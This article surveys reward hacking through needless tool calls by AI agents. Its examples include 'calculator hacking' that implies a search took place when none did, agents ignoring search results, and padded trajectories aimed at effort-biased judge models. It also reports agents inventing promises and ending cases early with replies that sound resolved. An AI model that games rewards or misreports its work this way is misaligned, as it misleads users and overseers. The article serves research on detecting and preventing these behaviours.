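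The cause was reportedly a training bug that rewarded superficial use of web tools. Neither of OpenAI's 2026 accounts describes the bug, but the explanation is plausible. If the reward depends only on whether the model used the browser, the model can earn it with the easiest call, and a sum is easier than a search that has to find something. The behaviour is partly padding, because the call may add nothing to the answer, and partly something closer to overcharging, because it leads the user to believe that a search supports the answer when no search took place.

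The behaviour continued in later models. Williams and colleagues had a language model grade replies from real ChatGPT conversations, with access to the reasoning behind each reply. The grader detected calculator hacking in 11.0 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.2 and 35.2 of every 100,000 by GPT-5.4. Williams and colleagues don't say why the rate rose.

The researchers were testing a way to find such problems before release. They took recent conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had the new model write another. This would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. But for GPT-5.4 it predicted a rate of only 1.7 per 100,000, about a twentieth of the actual rate and the largest error among the 20 behaviours they tracked. They attribute this error to differences between the simulation and the live service. The method can therefore reveal a new kind of needless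 call, but a low predicted rate is weak evidence that the problem has gone away.

### Calls whose results the agent ignores

An agent can also run a real search and then ignore what it finds. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2025) call this tool-call hacking in *Proof-of-Use*. They studied research agents that can search the web, read pages, and consult document collections and databases of linked facts. The usual reward for such agents combines a score for correctly formatted calls with a score for the final answer. An agent that already knows or guesses the answer can earn both scores without using the search results.

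Ma and colleagues describe two signs of needless tool calls: the agent's reasoning and answer stay the same when the tool results are meaningfully changed, and the agent comes to rely on a few tools or a fixed pattern of calls. An earlier agent, DeepResearcher, used a steadily narrower range of tools during training. This narrowing is weaker evidence than the first sign, because one tool may be the best for most of the questions, whereas changing the results directly tests whether the agent depends on them.

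Their remedy gives every returned passage an identification number. After each call, the agent must state whether the results were helpful and, if so, cite the passages it relied on. A step earns +1 if the statement is consistent, properly formatted, and cites only passages that exist, and −1 otherwise. The agent's citation score is the average of these step scores, so making more calls doesn't raise it.

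The citation score rewards one tool call whether or not the question needs it. An agent that answers without calling any tool gets 0, while one that makes a single pointless call and correctly reports that it didn't help gets +1. Citing a passage also doesn't prove that the agent used it.

Another part of the reward discourages false citations. Suppose the agent gives a 90% probability that a passage it cited is helpful. The training program then damages the passage and measures the probability again. If it falls to 30%, the agent earns 0.6, and if it stays at 90%, the agent earns nothing. A further reward depends on whether the final answer agrees with the cited evidence. As training goes on, these checks count for less and the correctness of the answer counts for more, which should also weaken the incentive to make one pointless call.

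### Searches triggered by a label

Even rewarding only correct answers can lead to needless tool calls. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small Qwen model on 500 factual questions, where a web search usually helps, and 500 mathematics problems, where running Python code usually helps. They added an irrelevant label to every factual question, such as a tag that looked like an entry in a web index. They then put the same label on mathematics problems and measured how often the model searched the web.

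The table shows results for three labels on two problem sets, GSM8K (school mathematics) and DeepMath (harder problems). The last column comes from models trained with a penalty for needless tool calls.

| Label | Problems | Search rate without label | Search rate with label | With label, after training with the charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | GSM8K | 0.9% | 40.1% | 0.2% |
| Web-index tag | DeepMath | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.0% |
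| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | 1.2% | 21.3% | 0.1% |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 1.8% | 9.5% | 0.2% |
| Request to put the answer in tags | GSM8K | 0.0% | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| Request to put the answer in tags | DeepMath | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% |

The model had learned to search when it saw the label instead of when the question required it. On GSM8K, the web-index tag raised the search rate by 39 percentage points, but accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it. The extra searches were padding, and a developer who measured only accuracy would hardly have noticed them.

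The lack of a penalty for needless calls didn't cause this by itself. The researchers varied how often the answer-tag label appeared on factual questions rather than mathematics problems. The model picked up the habit when at least 80% of the labelled questions were factual, but mostly didn't at 70% or less, even though needless searches still carried no penalty. Putting labels that looked like computer code on the mathematics problems also had little effect on how often the model ran Python on factual questions.

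Yang and colleagues attribute this difference to the model learning that searching helped and associating the label with searching. During training, its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. The meaning of the label also mattered. When the researchers put the code-like labels on the factual questions, search rates on mathematics rose by at most 3.5 percentage points. These conclusions rest on one short training run per condition, so the exact thresholds may not hold elsewhere.

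### Charging for unnecessary calls

The penalty in the last column of the table applies to each tool call that a judge model labels unnecessary. The judge model receives the question, the name of the tool and the input, and assesses whether a competent model could answer correctly without that tool. Each unnecessary call subtracts 0.5 points and a correct answer adds 1, so two such calls cancel out a correct answer.

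The charge cut the search rate on labelled problems to 0.3% or less. Accuracy on those problems was also higher with the charge for every label in both sets, so the searches it eliminated had not been helping.

The results are less informative about calls that help. The judge's instructions count double-checking as unnecessary. Suppose a check raises the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 90%. It adds 0.1 to the expected reward, but the penalty subtracts 0.5, so the model earns more by skipping it. The penalty could also discourage necessary calls if the judge mistakes them for unnecessary ones. Yang and colleagues report accuracy with the penalty only for mathematics, where a web search is rarely useful. Results for the factual questions would show whether the model still searched when it needed to.

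Unlike F1, the penalty doesn't require a reference list, so developers can use it where several sequences of calls would work. But it makes the reward depend on a judge model's ratings, which can be higher just because the agent used tools.

### A model that never used its tools

Discouraging calls can go too far. *S1-VL* (2026), from ScienceOne AI, describes a model that answers scientific questions about images. The model can write Python code to crop an image, enlarge part of it or adjust the contrast, and then reason about the new image. This helps with small details, such as the labels on a dense chart.

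The developers wanted to prevent repeated cropping, so they included an efficiency score in the reward:

reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.2 × efficiency

Efficiency was 1 for zero calls or one call and fell with each further call. The model learned never to use the tool.

The consistency score helps explain why. If the model made no call, the score measured only whether the reasoning supported the answer, but after a call, half of it depended on whether the last cropped image contained the information needed. A correct, well-reasoned answer therefore received the full 1.00 without a call and 0.85 with a poor crop. Early in training, the model was still bad at cropping, so a call risked lowering its reward and earned nothing by itself. Calls might have raised the reward later by improving answers, but the model stopped making them before it could learn to use them well.

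The revised formula gives an efficiency score of 0 for no calls and adds a bonus of 1 for making at least one:

reward = 0.5 × correctness + 0.3 × consistency + 0.1 × efficiency + 0.1 × bonus

Efficiency for n calls is ½ × (1 + cos((n − 1)π ÷ 7)), which falls smoothly from 1 at one call to 0 at the limit of eight. The table gives the reward for a correct answer with a full consistency score.

| Calls | Original reward | Revised reward |
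|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | less than 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 5 | less than 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 8 | less than 1.00 | 0.90 |

The revision stopped the model from avoiding tools, but it also rewards padding. A model that can answer at a glance gains 0.20 by making one good but needless crop, and even eight calls score higher than none. A useless crop also raises the total reward, because it loses 0.15 in consistency but gains 0.20 from efficiency and the bonus.

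This may do little harm during training, since the developers took the questions for this stage from examples they had chosen because image editing helped. This stage raised accuracy from 86.4% to 91.4% on HRBench-4K, a test with very detailed images, but accuracy on a medical test stayed at 62.1%. These scores show that the model learned to use the tool well where details matter, but they don't measure how often it crops images needlessly.

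The developers also discouraged needless calls through the examples they used before reinforcement training. They removed cropping from examples where it had added little and kept only the written reasoning, so that some examples showed the model answering directly. Without this step, the model often edited images needlessly, and accuracy on the medical test fell from 58.4% to 51.4%. The developers say the unnecessary calls interrupted reasoning that would otherwise have been sound.

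### Penalising both idleness and waste

Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long-MDR*, avoid paying for calls on questions that the agent answers correctly. They trained an agent that researches questions using web searches, web pages and images, with up to 75 rounds of tool use. A judge model scores the final answer from 0 to 1, allowing partial credit. The reward then changes by 0.10 for each of the following:

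| Behaviour | Change | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Idling: fewer than three tool calls | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts only |
| Using up a turn's token limit without a tool call or a correct answer | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts only |
| Repeating stock phrases that suggest the agent is stuck | −0.10 | Unsuccessful attempts only |
| Repeating a search, or nearly repeating one | −0.10 | All attempts |
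| Answering fully correctly without the system having forced a tool call | +0.10 | Successful attempts only |

The penalty for idling discourages the agent from giving up early, and the penalty for using up the token limit discourages endless reasoning within a single turn. Neither limits the total number of calls. An agent that finds the right answer after one search can stop without losing reward, whereas S1-VL's revised formula subtracts 0.20 from the reward for a correct answer reached without a call.

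The penalty for idling doesn't affect completely wrong answers, because the reward can't fall below zero. An agent that gives up after one search with a completely wrong answer scores 0, and so does one that fails after 20 searches. The penalty matters only for partly correct answers, where it might reduce a score of 0.4 to 0.3. It also creates a small incentive for padding in those cases, because an agent that has made two calls and expects its answer to be only partly correct can gain 0.10 with any third call that doesn't repeat an earlier search.

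Tai and colleagues also limited the agent's rounds of tool use, first to 25, then to 50 and finally to 75. Like a ceiling price, the limit kept a weak agent from prolonging attempts that were already failing. Collecting the attempts for one training step took an average of 14.8 minutes at the lowest limit and 25.3 minutes later in training. A separate run that allowed 75 rounds from the start did no better early on than with 25, and its results got worse as training continued.

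As the limit rose, the average number of calls per attempt went from 14.3 in the first five steps to 21.7 in the last five. Scores on a set of difficult browsing questions improved over the same period, so at least some of the extra calls were probably useful. But failed attempts used more calls on average than successful ones at every step the researchers plotted. That could mean the agent wasted calls, or that hard questions need more searching and still often end in failure. Tai and colleagues didn't train an agent without the penalties, so their results can't show how much padding the penalties prevented.

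## Judges that read an agent's work record

A judge model that reads an agent's whole trajectory can reward effort even without an explicit bonus for tool calls, if it treats a long record as a sign of good work. Developers use such judges because many agent tasks have no answer key. They give the judge the request, the steps and the final answer, then use its verdict to select the best of several attempts or to train the policy.

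### When visible effort pays

A judge's score encourages padding when four conditions hold together:

1. The result is costly to check.
2. The work record is easy to see.
3. The score rises with apparent effort when the result is the same.
4. Effort costs the agent little.

When an agent fixes a bug, a reliable set of tests shows within a minute whether the fix works. But an agent's report on whether a town should replace its water pipes might make 30 factual claims. If each takes ten minutes to verify, checking them all takes five hours and still doesn't show whether the advice is good.

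The software that runs both agents logs every step in a visible record, and neither agent pays for its computing time. But the bug fix is easy to check, so its grader can ignore the record, and 50 pointless file searches earn no reward. The report's grader can't easily tell whether the report is right, so it has a reason to look at how the agent worked. If the tests were poor, the coding task would have much the same problem, since someone would have to judge whatever the tests don't cover.

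Anyone can see at a glance that an agent took 80 steps, but working out which steps helped can take hours. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people label which steps made progress in records of agents operating a computer, and each record took between 5 and 20 hours to label. A grader with less time is likely to respond to how much the agent did, because that is easier to see.

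### How much weight the record deserves

The result of someone's work depends partly on luck, so it is an imperfect guide to how well they worked. In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), the economist Bengt Holmström showed that an employer should also base pay on another signal if it carries information about the employee's effort that the result doesn't contain, and should ignore the signal otherwise.

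Suppose careful research agents open a source before citing it 90% of the time and careless ones 30% of the time. When two reports look equally good, evidence that an agent opened a source before citing it triples the odds that the agent was careful, so the judge should take it into account. If careful and careless agents are equally likely to make more than 40 searches, the judge should ignore whether an agent did so, because it doesn't help tell them apart.

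In Holmström's model, the extra signal is valuable because it makes employees' pay depend less on luck, and employees dislike risk. This reason doesn't apply to a policy trained to maximise its average reward, which isn't risk-averse. The record can still help in training by making rewards less noisy and exposing faults that a grader that sees only the results would always miss.

How much weight a judge should give the record depends on how well it can assess the result. In the table, agents' true quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed. The best estimate then weights each source of information in proportion to 1 divided by its error variance and gives the remaining weight to the average quality of all agents.

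| | Bug fix with tests | Research report |
|---|---|---|
| Error variance when assessing the result | 0.01 | 4 |
| Error variance when judging from the record | 1 | 1 |
| Weight on the result | 98% | 11% |
| Weight on the record | 1% | 44% |

An agent that makes its record look one unit better gains 0.01 points on the bug fix and 0.44 on the report. Favouring busy records may therefore be reasonable if agents that did more work usually did better work. Training on the judge's score can destroy that link. Busy records score well, so the policy can learn to produce them whatever the quality of the result, which makes the record a worse guide to quality. The judge should then give the record less weight, but a judge model with fixed parameters and instructions does not adjust.

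*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), by Holmström and Paul Milgrom, extended the theory to jobs where the employer can measure only some of the work. If the parts of a job compete for an employee's time, paying more for the measured part draws time away from the rest. A teacher paid by test scores, for example, may neglect students' curiosity and creative thinking. The employer may do best with weak incentives or a flat wage.

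Suppose a research agent has 40 turns, which it can spend on new searches or on comparing its draft with the sources it has already found. The best report would come from 25 searches and 15 comparisons. If the judge adds 0.01 points per search and ignores the comparisons, the agent scores highest by spending all 40 turns on searches. Using a turn carries no penalty, but the number of turns is limited, so padding takes the place of useful work and makes the report worse. Leaving the steps out of the score is the equivalent of paying a flat wage. This works well for the bug fix but gives the grader of the report little evidence to judge by.

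### People who judge work by effort

Kruger, Wirtz, Van Boven and Altermatt (2004) proposed that people use effort as a rough guide to quality, and called this the effort heuristic. In three experiments, participants judged a poem, paintings, and medieval arms and armour, and rated the same work higher when they were led to believe it had taken more effort. Effort influenced them more when quality was harder to judge, as one would expect if they were using effort to estimate quality they couldn't easily assess.

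Later evidence is less consistent. Ziano, Yeung and colleagues (2023), in *"The Effort Heuristic" Revisited*, repeated two of the experiments with participants from MTurk and found the effect for paintings but not for the poem. A revised version of the poem experiment on Prolific gave mixed results. Cho and Schwarz (2008), in *Of great art and untalented artists*, led some participants to think that good art takes effort and others that it takes talent. The two groups drew different conclusions from the same information about effort. A judge model's instructions might similarly affect how it scores effort.

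In *The Labor Illusion*, Buell and Norton (2011) tested whether seeing a service's effort changes how people rate it. They had 266 people search for the same trip on a simulated travel website. While they waited, some saw only a progress bar, and others also saw a changing list of the sites being searched and the fares found so far. Everyone received the same flights and prices, but those who saw the list rated the service 5.36 on a seven-point scale, against 4.96 for the others.

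In a second experiment, 118 people each used two competing sites that returned the same results, one instantly and the other after a wait. The table shows how many preferred the slower site.

| Wait | Slower site showed its work | Slower site showed only a progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 62% | 42% |
| 60 seconds | 63% | 23% |

This is close to a direct test of the third condition, since only the appearance of work changed. Most people who saw the work accepted a delay that gained them nothing. But Buell and Norton attribute the effect partly to reciprocity, a feeling that one should repay a company that has worked hard. A judge model may have no such feeling, though it may have learned a similar preference from human writing and ratings. The human results therefore make effort bias in judge models plausible but don't establish it.

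### Effort bias in Plan-RewardBench

The evidence on judge models comes mainly from Plan-RewardBench, a set of 1,171 pairs of agent trajectories that Wang, Hu and colleagues published in April 2026 in *Aligning Agents via Planning*. Both trajectories in a pair respond to the same request with the same tools, and the grader must pick the better one. In one group of 275 pairs, the tools can't help. The user may ask something the agent can answer directly, or may need a tool the agent lacks.

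The researchers had several models attempt each task repeatedly, which supplied 70% of the trajectories. They made the rest by altering trajectories, either with fixed rules, such as inserting an unnecessary call, or by having a model make small edits. Three judges scored each trajectory from 1 to 5 against a rubric, and the researchers used the middle score. Large disagreements and ties went to a further review, and the researchers discarded cases that remained unclear. They then paired each high-scoring trajectory with a lower-scoring one, and kept the pair only if another judge, comparing the two directly, also preferred the higher-scoring one.

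Two people also judged 80 of the 275 pairs, choosing the better trajectory in each. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect, which shows that people can apply the rubric consistently. The benchmark's labels came from judge models, and the researchers don't report how often the two people agreed with those labels.

In this group, graders often marked down short, direct answers and preferred trajectories with unnecessary tool calls, a mistake Wang and colleagues call "effort bias." They warn that an agent could exploit this by padding its trajectory with irrelevant calls. The table shows how often six of the 21 graders picked the right trajectory in this group and, on average, across all seven groups. Guessing would give 50%.

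| Grader | Tools can't help | All groups |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.6% | 69.1% |
| GPT-5 | 69.7% | 68.5% |
| Inf-ORM-Llama3.1-70B (reward model) | 66.9% | 69.2% |
| Qwen-Plus | 63.7% | 70.0% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 52.6% | 61.1% |
| Llama-3.2-8B | 50.5% | 50.7% |

These figures don't measure effort bias. The most common fault in this group's rejected trajectories was falsely claiming to have a tool or to have used one. In a published example, a parent asks about storms in Tampa Bay, and the agent's only tools search for wallpaper. The preferred trajectory is the one that misleads the parent less about what the agent can do. Neither trajectory calls a tool, so a grader that picks the wrong one isn't rewarding effort.

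The preferred and rejected trajectories also had nearly the same average length, 1,363 and 1,358 tokens, including about 1,000 tokens that describe the tools. This rules out a general preference for length as the main reason for the low scores, but it suggests that few of the rejected trajectories contained much padding. Wang and colleagues give no count of the mistakes they call effort bias, so their account is good evidence that the bias occurs, but not of how common it is. The graders they tested are older than the best models of late 2026.

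A direct test would add useless steps to a good trajectory and change nothing else. *BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) defines a test that repeats steps at the end of a correct trajectory and measures how often a judge prefers the longer version, but it reports no results for agents. Its results are for ordinary answers padded with repeated sentences, judged by a single small model, a compressed version of Qwen2.5-7B. The model preferred the padded answer in 7.5% of comparisons in English, 17.5% in Arabic and Swahili, and 25% in Hindi. Each language had 40 comparisons, so these rates represent between 3 and 10 mistakes. The model usually did not favour crude repetition, but repeated sentences are easier to detect than an unnecessary search that looks plausible.

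Padding may also make a judge less accurate. On Plan-RewardBench, accuracy fell sharply once the input exceeded 32,000 tokens, and several graders then did worse than guessing. An agent could gain by padding its record even if the judge doesn't reward effort, because the agent's mistakes become harder to find.

### What a judge misses without the record

Given these problems, a developer might hide the record from the judge and grade only the result. That works when the result shows everything that matters, but an agent can produce a good-looking result through luck, unsafe steps or fabrication.

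In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) tested this with a simulated customer-support desk. Before paying a refund, the agent must identify the customer, look up the order, read the policy and confirm that the order is eligible. Mohammadi created 300 faulty runs by changing one step in correct runs, and mixed them with 100 correct runs. In 200 of the faulty runs, the final reply stayed the same. For example, an agent might pay the right refund without checking eligibility, which causes harm only when a customer isn't eligible.

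A judge that saw only the request and the reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these 200 faults, depending on the type. But it flagged the original, correct versions just as often, because the text it read was identical in both. When the same model was given every step and told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 correct runs.

Even with the record, the step-checking judge missed most invented promises. In another 50 faulty runs, Mohammadi added one of four such promises to the reply, such as a claim to have cancelled a subscription that nobody had mentioned. The judge caught one of the four all 8 times it appeared, but caught the other three only once in 42 cases. It tended to confirm that the agent had followed the procedure and overlook the false sentence at the end. Artificial faults may also be easier to catch than real ones. When a model handled 60 cases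 itself, an automatic check found fault with 13, and the judge flagged only 6 of those in a later run. In the other seven, the agent had stopped early and written a reply that sounded as if it had resolved the case.

OSWorld-Pro adds two more reasons to read the record. Its tasks average about nine subgoals, which the agent must reach in order. A test of the final file gives zero both to an agent that fails at the first subgoal and to one that fails at the ninth. It also can't distinguish an agent that did the work from one that broke into a server to copy the answer.

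A judge that reads the record can also detect padding. On one task, Claude Opus 5 reached every subgoal but at one point spent 59 steps on actions unrelated to the goal. A test of the result alone would have given it full marks. The table shows that the number of steps was only weakly related to success.

| Model | Tasks fully completed | Steps per task | Steps per completed subgoal |
|---|---|---|---|
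| Claude Opus 4.8 | 77.7% | 67 | 6.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76.4% | 109 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.8% | 53 | 4.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 39.3% | 42 | 5.1 |
| MiniMax M3 | 28.9% | 201 | 21.2 |

A judge that treated more steps as a sign of quality would rank MiniMax M3 first, though it completed the fewest tasks of the five models. Steps are only a rough measure of effort here, because a model can put several actions into one step.

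### Checking steps without paying for their number

A judge can give credit for milestones instead of activity. In OSWorld-Pro, an agent earns credit once for each subgoal it reaches, however many steps that takes, and the steps per subgoal are reported separately as a measure of efficiency. Each task has a fixed set of subgoals, so an agent can't earn more credit just by adding steps.

Milestones are also easier to judge than single steps. The best judge model agreed with human labels 94.1% of the time on whether an agent had completed a subgoal, close to the 95.6% agreement between people. Its F1 score for judging whether a single step made progress was 74.7%, compared with 94.1% for people. Rewarding each step that looks helpful would therefore depend on less reliable judgements than rewarding each completed subgoal, and would also give the agent a reason to take more steps.

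Another approach uses the record only to lower a score. Plan-RewardBench's rubric for requests where tools can't help gives 5 points to an honest direct answer, 3 to one with an unnecessary call, and 1 to one that invents a tool result. For longer tasks, the benchmark counts a call as redundant if it repeats an earlier successful call with the same inputs. Retrying after an error doesn't count, nor does refreshing information at the user's request. A penalty on all repetition would discourage useful retries. But graders may need help telling useful retries from useless ones, since Wang and colleagues found that graders tended to reward any retry after an error, even an identical call that was bound to fail again.

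Judges can often recognise needless steps if the instructions ask about them. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested judges on 292 expert-labelled records of web agents. When asked directly whether the agent had repeated actions unnecessarily, all the judges did well, with F1 scores between 84% and 90%. In one of Mohammadi's faults, the agent looked up the order a second time when it should have read the refund policy. A judge that saw every step flagged this in only 6 of 50 cases when told to assess the reply, but in all 50 when told to check each step. Effort bias may therefore come partly from asking judges which trajectory is better overall without telling them whether to penalise needless work.

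For the report on water pipes, the judge could pick five of the 30 claims at random and try to trace each one to a passage the agent had read. If the record supports 24 of the claims, each pick has an 80% chance of passing, and running 40 more searches without changing the report wouldn't improve that chance. But the agent could still raise it to 85% (34 of 40) by padding the report with ten trivial but well-sourced claims. The judge should therefore pick only from the claims that the recommendation depends on, and check separately whether the conclusion follows from them.

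Some judges can also run code or open files themselves, so they depend less on the agent's account. According to *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), earlier work assessed such judges only on overall accuracy, so it did not show whether they are still biased.

Developers can test any of these designs before training on it by combining KC's padded trajectories with Mohammadi's comparison of faulty runs and their originals. They would take 100 finished trajectories, add ten needless searches to each without changing the answer, and compare the scores. If the padded versions scored higher on average, the judge would have an effort bias. The test also needs copies with an essential check removed, because a judge that ignored the record would show no effort bias but would miss every skipped check.
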